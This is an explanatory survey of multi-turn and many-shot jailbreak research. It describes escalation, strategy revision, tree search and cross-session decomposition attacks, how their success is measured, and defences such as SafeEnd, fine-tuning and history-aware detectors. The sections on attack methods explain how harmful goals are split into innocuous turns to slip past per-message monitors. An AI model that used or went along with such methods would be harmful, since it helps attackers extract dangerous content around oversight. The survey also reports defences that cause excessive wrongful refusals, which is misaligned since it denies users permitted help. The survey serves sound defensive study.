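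Russinovich and colleagues compare their method, Crescendo, to the foot-in-the-door tactic from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Another method, named Foot-in-the-Door, starts with safe topics related to its target and asks gradually more sensitive questions until it reaches that target. *SoK* classifies Foot-in-the-Door as pure escalation, and Crescendo as both escalation and strategy revision. The name describes the pattern of requests and doesn't show that a language model feels the pressure to be consistent that a person might.

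Each message in a well-executed escalation attack looks harmless, so a monitor that reads one message at a time will probably miss the attacker's goal. Someone who reads the session from the beginning can see what the questions are leading to, perhaps before the attacker sends the last one.

### Revising the strategy

In the second type, the attacker improves the plan itself. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides this work among four roles, all played by language models. A planner writes several plans, each with a persona, a setting and a route from a neutral topic to the target. An attacker turns a plan into messages. A verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, a prompt optimizer rewrites the message. If a plan runs out before the attack has worked, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far.

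X-Teaming succeeded on 96.2% of HarmBench requests against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people regarded as nearly immune to single-turn attacks. Successful conversations averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the model, while many-shot prompts can run to tens of thousands. Context length therefore can't be the main reason the multi-turn attacks worked.

GPT-4o was both the verifier that guided the attack and the judge that decided whether it had succeeded, which weakens the result. An attack that is revised until a particular judge marks it as successful may exploit that judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two other classifiers. HarmBench's classifier agreed 84.5% of the time and Llama Guard 69%, so a fair number of the reported successes may be doubtful.

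The strategy never appears in the conversation, so a monitor has to infer it from the sequence of turns, such as a refusal followed by a new persona asking for much the same thing. This usually requires the whole session. All six methods whose aim is visible in one turn belong to both this type and escalation. Two of them follow a fixed plan in which the messages become steadily more direct, so a late message can reveal the aim by itself.

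### Exploring several branches

A player who can return to an earlier point in the quiz conversation doesn't have to commit to one line of questioning. Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, turn this into a tree search, much as a chess program considers several moves before choosing one. Each node of the tree is a conversation so far. An attacking model writes several possible next messages, sends each in its own copy of the conversation, and scores the replies for partial compliance. It continues the promising branches, drops the others, and uses what it learned in one branch to write messages in the rest. (Zhou and Arel credit an AI system with the main intellectual contribution to the work.)

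In the full version of the loop, H becomes a set of histories, and a shared state passes information between them. Zhou and Arel also suggest adding up the partial scores over a conversation and counting the attack as a success if the total is high enough, even if no single reply is fully harmful. Their reported success rates count only attacks that produced at least one fully harmful reply.

Tree search had a reported 97% success rate against GPT-4 in a single run, compared with 32% for Crescendo. But a run of tree search used about 48 queries, while a run of Crescendo used only 6. With ten runs and 60 queries, Crescendo reached 71%. Tree search still did better, but by a much smaller margin than the single-run comparison suggests.

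According to *SoK*, a defender needs to examine related branches together, because each may look ordinary and the search is visible only in how they relate. This seems right about the search but probably overstates how well the attack is hidden. The successful branch is a complete conversation that ends in a harmful reply, so a monitor that reads the whole session could catch it. A defender who looks only at that branch misses the failed attempts, which would have given an earlier warning.

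### Splitting the goal across sessions

The player could also split the question across separate chats, which researchers call decomposition. In one chat they ask what the founder's first recipe was, and the assistant says baked custard. In a new chat they ask which spice usually goes on baked custard. Neither question mentions the quiz, and the player combines the answers outside both chats.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, study an attacker with two models. One is weak but refuses nothing, and the other is strong but refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them in separate contexts, and the weak model assembles the result. To measure how much the strong model helped, they define misuse uplift as

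Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is now a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model could already do everything, the uplift would be zero even if the strong model answered every question.

They tested this on 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and scored 1.3%. Crescendo raised this to 13.0% and decomposition to 45.3%. Decomposition had no such advantage on models that refused less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, it scored 79.3% and Crescendo scored 86.0%. This makes sense if decomposition works mainly by avoiding refusals. The scores overstate the danger somewhat, since guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test.

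People already misuse chatbots in this piecemeal way. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report about fraudsters who used language models for each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Requests for help with a cover letter or interview preparation are ordinary.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when an attacker splits a task, no single answer needs to be one that the service prohibits, so the aim is visible only if the service can link the sessions. Filtering each reply can stop the other three types at the last step, but it may therefore find nothing in a split task. Spreading the questions over several accounts makes the sessions even harder to link.

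### How human attackers changed the tests

Much of the interest in multi-turn attacks dates from 2024, when several new defences had brought attack success rates close to zero on the standard tests. Those tests used automated attacks that sent a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) examined whether the defences also worked against human attackers. The study came from Scale AI, a company that employs red-teamers to attack systems and find their weaknesses.

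The red-teamers used a chat interface and couldn't inspect the models' internals or edit the assistant's replies. They tested four defences, all built on versions of Llama 3, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then filtered out any successes it didn't classify as harmful.

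| Defence | Human success rate | At least one of six automated attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which disrupts the model's internal signals when they turn harmful | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its internal signals | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET, a commercial defence related to RR | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' figure) |

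The CYGNET defence also looked safer than RR against automated attacks, but human red-teamers broke it more often. Their successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average. In a separate test, the red-teamers recovered biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. Their success rate on the questions was 26 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined.

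About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, but multi-turn conversation may not explain the whole gap between the human and automated attacks. The human attackers were experienced, up to three of them could try each request, and they could adjust how random the model's replies were. Li and colleagues didn't test a group of people limited to one message, so their study can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of human skill. They warn against treating the figures as a like-for-like comparison. The result matters for defenders either way, because real attackers are people and can use as many turns as they like.

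Some red-teamers also thought the defences made the models worse to use. One complained that a model defended with RR could produce gibberish when asked a general question about what doctors do, because the answer would eventually mention disease.

Russinovich and colleagues had objected a few months earlier that every existing benchmark was single-turn. The Scale AI study showed how much such benchmarks could miss, and it gave other researchers 537 successful conversations to test with. Later work found a similar gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks without human attackers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a defence of the same kind as RR, which earlier work had found to hold single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, though the automated judge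 sometimes overstated their success.

Multi-turn data then became a normal part of testing and training. Rahman and colleagues released 30,000 conversations for safety training. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Scale AI conversations and other sources to build a test set of 10,389 attacks with 2,665 distinct harmful aims.

Multi-turn attacks can build up a conversation history and adapt to the model's replies, but a fixed test set reproduces only the history. Rahman and colleagues show how much adapting can matter. They tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained on conversations from ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn attack. ActorAttack succeeded 21.4% of the time against this model, while X-Teaming, which revised its plans as it went, succeeded 91.8% of the time.

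## Why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed and how their success is measured

Multi-turn jailbreaks have two competing explanations, which *SoK* calls accumulation and organization. The accumulation explanation is that a long conversation weakens a model's safety behaviour regardless of its content. If the organization explanation is right, the attack works because of how the attacker arranges the turns, so a well-ordered conversation should succeed more often than a disordered one of the same length.

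Much of the evidence that multi-turn jailbreaks work through an effect that accumulates over turns also fits other explanations. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for attacks over five turns and 35% for single-turn attacks, and suggests that long interactions weaken the model's defences. But the five-turn attacker could also adapt to the model's replies and had more chances to succeed. Song and colleagues found that the gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks widened as the number of turns grew, but they used a different tool to write their single-turn prompts.

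### Separating order from length

*SoK* reports two experiments designed to separate the explanations. The first compared three ways of making 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The attacker either asked once, asked again with slight rewording after each refusal (up to ten times), or used Foot-in-the-Door to escalate over up to ten turns. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repeated asking 18% and Foot-in-the-Door 71%. The pattern was similar on the other three models. Repeated asking had a success rate 2 to 6 percentage points higher than the direct request, and Foot-in-the-Door had one 35 to 59 points higher than repeated asking.

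So extra turns alone don't achieve much. It's less clear that order makes the difference, because the conversations also differed in content. Repeated asking fills the history with refusals, and a model that picks up patterns from its context may continue refusing, whereas Foot-in-the-Door fills the history with helpful answers. A better test of length would have put harmless exchanges before the harmful request.

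The second experiment comes closer to this. The attacker asked a series of preliminary questions, each labeled by how harmful it was, then made one of 50 harmful requests. The number of turns stayed the same, but the questions either became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout or came in random order.

| Model | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
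| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Escalation tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral, although *SoK* describes it as the strongest schedule on all seven models. It beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. Small differences in the table mean little, because another *SoK* experiment used a steadily rising schedule on the same models and got a success rate of 96% instead of 74% on ChatGLM, and 68% instead of 82% on Llama-3.

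The Vicuna results are the most informative. Asking the questions in random order worked very poorly, so order mattered, but escalating worked no better than staying mild. Random order may have done so poorly because it can put a blunt question too early.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, similarly found that successful five-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B typically began with harmless messages and became more harmful later. Failed attacks often became harmful too soon or stayed harmless for too long. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

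He and colleagues also deleted earlier exchanges from finished attacks, one at a time, and let the model answer the last message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of these deletions made the attack fail, and the rest did not change the outcome. If accumulated length were the main cause of success, which exchange was deleted would probably matter less. These proportions are rough because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so some attacks would have failed without any deletion. Two exchanges may also serve the same purpose, in which case deleting either one makes no difference but deleting both would.

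Planning also affects the success rate, even under a fixed turn limit. *SoK* tested three versions of X-Teaming with a limit of seven turns. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with a single fixed plan, 64% when it chose among several plans by their scores, and 82% when a language model revised the approach. The versions ranked in the same order on the other three models. Because they differed in several ways at once, the experiment doesn't show which part of the planning helped.

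### How much of the conversation an attack needs

In October, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a conversation an attacker needs in order to repeat its result. They took a conversation that had reached a score v at turn j, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the last k again, word for word, in a new conversation. The model wrote new replies, which reached a score ṽₖ. The effective horizon H is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original progress:

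H = min {k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

Here ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovery. Dividing H by j gives the share of the messages the attacker needed.

In the Larkfield quiz, for example, the player sent four messages: a question about the rules, a direct request for the answer, a request for a hint, and a request to explain the hint. The last message makes no sense alone, but the last two would probably get the assistant to say "nutmeg" again in a new chat. The effective horizon would then be two messages out of four, or 0.5.

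Wei and colleagues found about the same ratio in real attacks. They tested X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, against Llama-3.1-8B. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the ratio averaged between about 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger run with X-Teaming, it averaged 0.51 across 111 successful five-turn attacks.

The other half of the messages could still have been useful. The quiz player asked for a hint only because the direct request had failed. Once the player knows which two messages work, the refusal is unnecessary, but without it the player might never have thought of them. The effective horizon measures what an attacker needs to repeat an attack, and discovering the attack may take much more. Wei and colleagues make this distinction, and one of their training experiments supports it. When they gave messages before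 the effective horizon no credit for an attack's success, the trained attacker did worse than usual in four of nine tests and better in five. Giving those messages reduced credit helped in all nine, so they seem to matter less than the later messages, but the attacker still seems to learn something from them.

Random variation in the model's replies probably also makes the horizon look shorter than it is. Each value of k gives the attack another chance to reach the required score, so a single lucky reply to a short sequence is enough to set the horizon. Wei and colleagues suggest replaying each sequence several times to get a more reliable estimate.

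Another of their experiments is more relevant to accumulation. They took attacks that had failed after five turns and resumed them from the highest-scoring point for up to five more turns. Across six models, this raised X-Teaming's success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the attacker kept the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when it kept only the messages within the effective horizon. If a longer history weakened safety behaviour by itself, cutting it should have lowered the success rate. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because finding the shorter history takes extra queries.

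The same experiment gives success rates for some 2026 models. These are the rates after the first five turns, on 159 HarmBench requests, before any continuation:

| Model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

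The four newer models were much more resistant than the two older ones, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, though X-Teaming still succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash almost half the time. The rates might be higher with a stronger attacker than Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old open model. Five more turns with the full failed conversation also raised X-Teaming's rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8% to 22.0%, and restarting from the shortened history raised it to 33.9%.

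### Putting the conversation into one prompt

An attacker who already has the messages may not need the conversation. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took the 537 successful conversations from the Scale AI study and put the attacker's messages from each into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The study tried three layouts, including a numbered list, and compared the results with those of the original conversations.

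Their headline result is that single prompts beat the conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, with the success rate on GPT-4o rising from 71.5% to 89.0%. But the 89.0% takes the most harmful of three replies, one for each layout, and compares it with a single run of the conversation. Individually, the layouts scored 68.2%, 81.4% and 85.8%. On Llama-3-70B, all three did worse than the conversation (59.2% to 63.1%, against 67.0%), and only the best-of-three figure was higher. On GPT-4o mini, replies to the single prompts were also less often rated maximally harmful (15.6% to 22.9%, against 31.7% for the conversations).

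Even without the best-of-three figures, the single prompts did roughly as well as the conversations on most models. This is some evidence against the accumulation explanation, because the single prompts averaged only about 1,100 tokens, compared with 2,700 for the conversations. It also suggests that a model sometimes complies without having written helpful replies first. But the human red-teamers wrote those messages while reading a model's replies, so the study, like the effective horizon, shows only that an attacker can repeat an attack without the full conversation.

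### What retries do to a success rate

Retries can raise a success rate without improving the attack, as in best-of-three figures. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The increase depends on how the successes are distributed across requests. An attack that always works on one request in twenty and never works on the rest also has a 5% success rate for one attempt, but its rate is still 5% after ten because retrying a failed request never succeeds.

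Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. Song and colleagues measured success within one, five and ten attempts for several sets of fixed multi-turn attacks. For one set, RedQueen, the success rate on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 6.2% with one attempt to 21.8% with ten, with Llama Guard as the judge. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached about 47%. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, with a GPT model as the judge, the rate for the same set rose from 2.9% to 22.5%, close to the 25% expected from independent attempts. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of retries, since no standard correction exists.

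In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and how researchers combine attempts. Two rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable things. Otherwise, they argue, it's like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem.

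Extra chances could explain the whole difference between one turn and five in *AutoAdv*'s results, but only if the requests were all about equally hard. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86% *AutoAdv* reports for five turns.

By the same calculation, ten independent attempts at 12% each would give a 72% chance of at least one success, almost exactly the rate for Foot-in-the-Door on GPT-4o, but repeated asking in *SoK* reached only 18%. Some requests may have been much harder than others, or earlier refusals may have made further refusals more likely. Sending each direct request in ten new chats would help distinguish these explanations. *SoK* repeated requests only within one conversation, so it shows that escalation works better than repeated asking in the same chat, but not that it works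 better than retrying in new ones.

### Search budgets and judges

*MT-JailBench* tests how much the rules of an experiment affect its results. It ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 exchanges per request and each attack's usual retries and restarts. It then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. For both budgets, it compared the verdict of the attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o:

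| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack, which plans a series of messages and backtracks when they fail, scores highest under the original rules, but Crescendo scores highest with the smaller budget and three judges. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer restart with a new plan, so a large part of its original rate came from having more chances. Crescendo did slightly better with fewer exchanges, probably by chance.

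The judge mattered even more for some attacks. With 50 exchanges, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. All three were GPT-4o with different sets of instructions, so the drop came from how the researchers worded the definition of success. Under one set, GPT-4o chose between "safe" and "unsafe", and under another it gave a score from 1 to 5.

But the true success rate may be higher than 17.6%. A rule that requires three judges to agree will miss some real successes. An attack also stops once its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation that might have produced a more harmful response. With a stricter judge, Foot-in-the-Door might have continued and satisfied all three.

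The ranking of attacks also changes with the target model. With the smaller budget and three judges, X-Teaming succeeded more often than Crescendo on GPT-5 (25.2% against 18.3%). In a separate test with up to 20 exchanges and one judge, Crescendo succeeded more often than X-Teaming on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8% against 3.1%). Both rates on Claude are well below the 71% that He and Li found for many-shot jailbreaking on the same model, also with HarmBench requests, though their judge and settings were different.

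Comparing automated judges with human verdicts doesn't identify one best judge either. Song and colleagues tested Llama Guard and a GPT judge this way. On replies from the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2% of the time and the GPT judge 13.4%. On replies from GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge agreed more often, at 91.3% compared with Llama Guard's 79.2%. Llama Guard also marked 60% of the harmless DeepSeek replies as harmful.

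Using the same judge for every attack doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different mistakes on different attacks. If p is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the measured rate is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose two attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge recognizes 90% of the real successes. The first attack's failures are blunt refusals, which the judge miscounts as successes 2% of the time. The second attack's failures are long, relevant answers that leave out anything dangerous, and the judge miscounts 30% of those as successes. The measured success rates would be about 20% and 42%, although the attacks are equally effective.

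The first experiment in *SoK* compared repeated asking with Foot-in-the-Door, the attack whose results changed most with the judge in *MT-JailBench*. *SoK* used GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's standard instructions instead of Foot-in-the-Door's own judge, and counted a request as a success if any reply within the turn limit scored at least 4 out of 5. The fall from 86.8% to 17.6% therefore can't be applied directly to *SoK*'s figure of 71%.

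Still, *SoK* relied on one judge, and repeated asking probably produces more plain refusals, which are easier to judge correctly. The judge's errors could therefore have inflated Foot-in-the-Door's rate more. In the worst case, if the judge was as lenient as Foot-in-the-Door's own, that rate would fall to about 18% and the advantage over repeated asking would vanish. Nothing in *SoK* shows that the judge was that lenient, and running several judges on the same conversations would settle the question. For now, the experiment is stronger evidence that escalation helps than of the size of its effect.

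The experiment on the order of questions is less vulnerable to this problem. All three schedules ended with the same harmful request, so the judge's mistakes should be more similar across them. But in that experiment, escalation clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the seven models.

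## Defences against many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks

To defend against these jailbreaks, Larkfield could add text to the prompt before the model reads it. The model's developer could train it to resist long attacks. Either could run a separate monitor that reads the conversation and blocks a message or a reply. Few of the tests below include an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Adding text to the prompt

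Anil and colleagues tested two defences against many-shot jailbreaking. Putting examples of refusals before the incoming prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* groups the warning with methods that classify a prompt and change it before the model reads it, so an application could add the warning only to suspicious prompts.

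Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal can be enough to counter hundreds of examples of compliance if it comes last. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines. They tested this exchange in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B, using HarmBench requests.

| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot success rate | Crescendo success rate |
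|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attacker's examples | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

With SafeEnd, the many-shot success rate stayed at or below 4.2% for prompts with 32 to 256 harmful examples. (Chen and colleagues give the success rate without a defence as 63.5%, but link it to 32 examples in one place and 64 in another.) The result fits Dai and Patel's finding that the examples nearest the end of a prompt have the most influence. That finding may also explain why the warning worked so much better than the refusals in the 2024 test, since part of the warning came after the attacker's text.

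SafeEnd added only about 0.05 seconds per query and caused few additional wrongful refusals. Llama's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. The largest increase was on a similar set, OKTest, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. The user's real question now comes before a completed exchange, so it's surprising that the model still answers ordinary questions almost as well as before. The judge, Llama Guard, checked only for unsafe content, so a reply that ignored the harmful request would also have counted as a success for the defence. Crescendo and X-Teaming adapt to the model's replies, but neither was designed to defeat SafeEnd. An attacker who knew about the fixed example could write a request that took account of it. Chen and colleagues also ask for tests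 with "more adaptive adversaries".

A warning can also cover a whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the model to review the full history before each reply and consider the user's ultimate goal. The prompt tells the model to decline if harmless-looking steps are leading towards harm, but not to refuse just because a subject is sensitive. The weakness of this approach is that the attacker is trying to influence the same model that does the checking.

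### Training against many-shot attacks

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the starting point of the many-shot curve without reducing its exponent, so attackers could still succeed by adding examples. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report that training can flatten the curve. They combined training with input cleaning, in which the application removes any role markers from the user's text. An attacker then has to make up labels and can't pass off invented replies as real assistant turns.

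They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply (half of them with made-up labels), ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that require in-context learning. They then attacked the original and fine-tuned models with 48 examples and had two language models judge whether each reply was appropriate.

| Examples in the attack | Original model | Original model, cleaned input | Trained model | Trained model, cleaned input |
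|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful questions | 54–56% appropriate | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Insults to the user | 3–4% appropriate | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Cleaning alone worked well against harmful questions but much less well against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because a small model struggles to interpret unfamiliar labels. A larger model might interpret them easily, so cleaning would protect it less.

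Training made the curve roughly flat or reversed it on three of the four sets of attacks, and only made the slope shallower on the fourth. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on that fourth set would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they put the model's context window at about 8,000 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the attack would fit.

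Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to the made-up labels, because training without these labels didn't carry over to new attacks. Prompt length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues tested longer attacks than they had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as those they tested. Their flat curves therefore don't show how the defence handles attacks longer than the training prompts.

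The defence had a small but noticeable effect on ordinary abilities. The trained model learned a new task from examples as well as the original did, so the defence didn't seem to damage in-context learning. It also refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 7.73 out of 10, close to the original's 7.85. But when judges compared everyday chat replies side by side, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the trained model's 18 to 22%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied conversations in the training data would fix this.

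They rejected one variation that also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies. They hoped this would sharpen the distinction between real and fake turns. It flattened the curve even more and the tests looked good, but they thought the risk of teaching the model bad behaviour was too high.

### Training on multi-turn conversations

Developers can also train a model on multi-turn attacks. One method, MTSA, uses reinforcement learning on conversations from repeated red-teaming. Another, MUSE, searches for successful attack conversations and trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Chen and colleagues compared both with SafeEnd on Llama-3.1-8B.

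| Defence | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Score on school maths problems | Wrongful refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 78.1% | 9.0% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 74.8% | not reported |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 9.2% |

Both training methods cut attack success rates by more than half, but about a quarter to a third of the attacks still worked. Both also lowered scores on the maths problems by a few points, and MUSE tripled the rate of wrongful refusals. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they may not reflect the best results the training can achieve.

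X-Teaming's success against a model trained on ActorAttack conversations suggests that training on one attack may also give little protection against another. Even if a developer keeps adding new attacks to the training data, an attacker can succeed by finding one that is missing.

### Why a filter needs the conversation

A filter that read only the last message in the Larkfield quiz, a request to explain a hint, would have missed the attack. Making the filter more sensitive wouldn't solve this, because customers ask assistants to explain things all the time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues more generally that a score for one prompt can't capture an intention split across turns or planted in a retrieved document.

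Giving an ordinary filter the whole conversation helps less than one might expect. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested a group of small classifiers, trained only on single prompts, on 2,400 conversations. Their best F1 score was 0.704. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the filter flags):

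F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best method tested scored 0.704. This is not much better than the score of about 0.67 that a filter would get by flagging every conversation, because roughly half of the test set was attacks. The classifiers could also process only 512 tokens at a time, which cut off the end of some conversations, where an escalating attack is usually most obvious.

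Scoring each message and averaging the scores doesn't work well. Nine messages that score 1 out of 5 and one that scores 5 average 1.4, which looks safe. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) instead proposes keeping a running record of how far the subject has drifted, what the assistant has already disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. The paper also measures how quickly a detector reacts, since an alarm after the harmful reply is of limited use.

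### Detectors that read the whole session

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a detector that needs no training. Language models make three judgments. One rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5, one decides whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and one decides whether the assistant's last reply could help someone cause harm. THRD combines them into a score:

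F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

- R is the rating of the current message.
- h is a fixed number γ if the conversation up to the previous turn looked harmful, and 0 otherwise.
- r is γ if the previous reply looked potentially helpful to an attacker, and 0 otherwise.
- α and β set how much weight each warning gets.

The term in brackets shrinks as R grows, so the history matters most when the current message looks mild. Suppose γ is 2 and both weights are 0.5. If both warnings are present, the square root equals 2, and a message rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, instead of the 3 it would score with a clean history. THRD adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns in a row.

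The model answers normally if the final score is at most 2.0, answers with extra safety instructions if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation.

The THRD defence cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models. Ma and colleagues also tested two defences that judge each turn separately. These limited Tempest's tree search to success rates of 2% to 7%, in some cases about as low as with THRD, but were much less effective against X-Teaming. With one of them, SAGE, 86.2% of X-Teaming's attacks on Qwen succeeded, and Llama refused 99.6% of the harmless XSTest questions.

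The timing of THRD's first refusal shows why history is useful. THRD refused only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first message, and it first refused most attacks at the second. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before the detector read it, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as evidence that the detector uses the order of the turns, but the changes are tiny. The detector seems to get most of its information from the content of the history, even if the attacker needed a particular order to produce that content.

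THRD's main practical problem is its speed. It added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, using a single consumer graphics card, which is far too slow for a shop's chat window. The permanent refusal is another drawback, and XSTest doesn't measure its effect because the test's questions are single messages. If an ordinary message had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 20 messages would have an 18% chance of triggering the permanent refusal (1 − 0.99²⁰). Without the permanent refusal, though, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks built specifically against THRD might succeed more often.

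According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), TurnGate, a trained alternative, reads the conversation history together with the reply the model is about to give, and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm. In its original training, each decision to pass or block also earned credit for what happened later in the conversation. Wei and colleagues reduced how many later turns counted and found almost no change in performance, even when a decision earned credit only for the current turn. Developers may therefore be able to train such detectors more simply. The detector still read the whole conversation, so the result doesn't show that it can ignore history.

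*Conf-Guard* (2026) treats defence as a matter of deciding when to end a conversation, since stopping too early frustrates the user and stopping too late exposes a harmful reply. The method aims to stop no later than the last acceptable turn, with a probability that the operator chooses. The model must write each reply before the detector can decide whether to withhold it. Guarantees of this kind usually assume that new conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an adaptive attacker has an incentive to violate that assumption.

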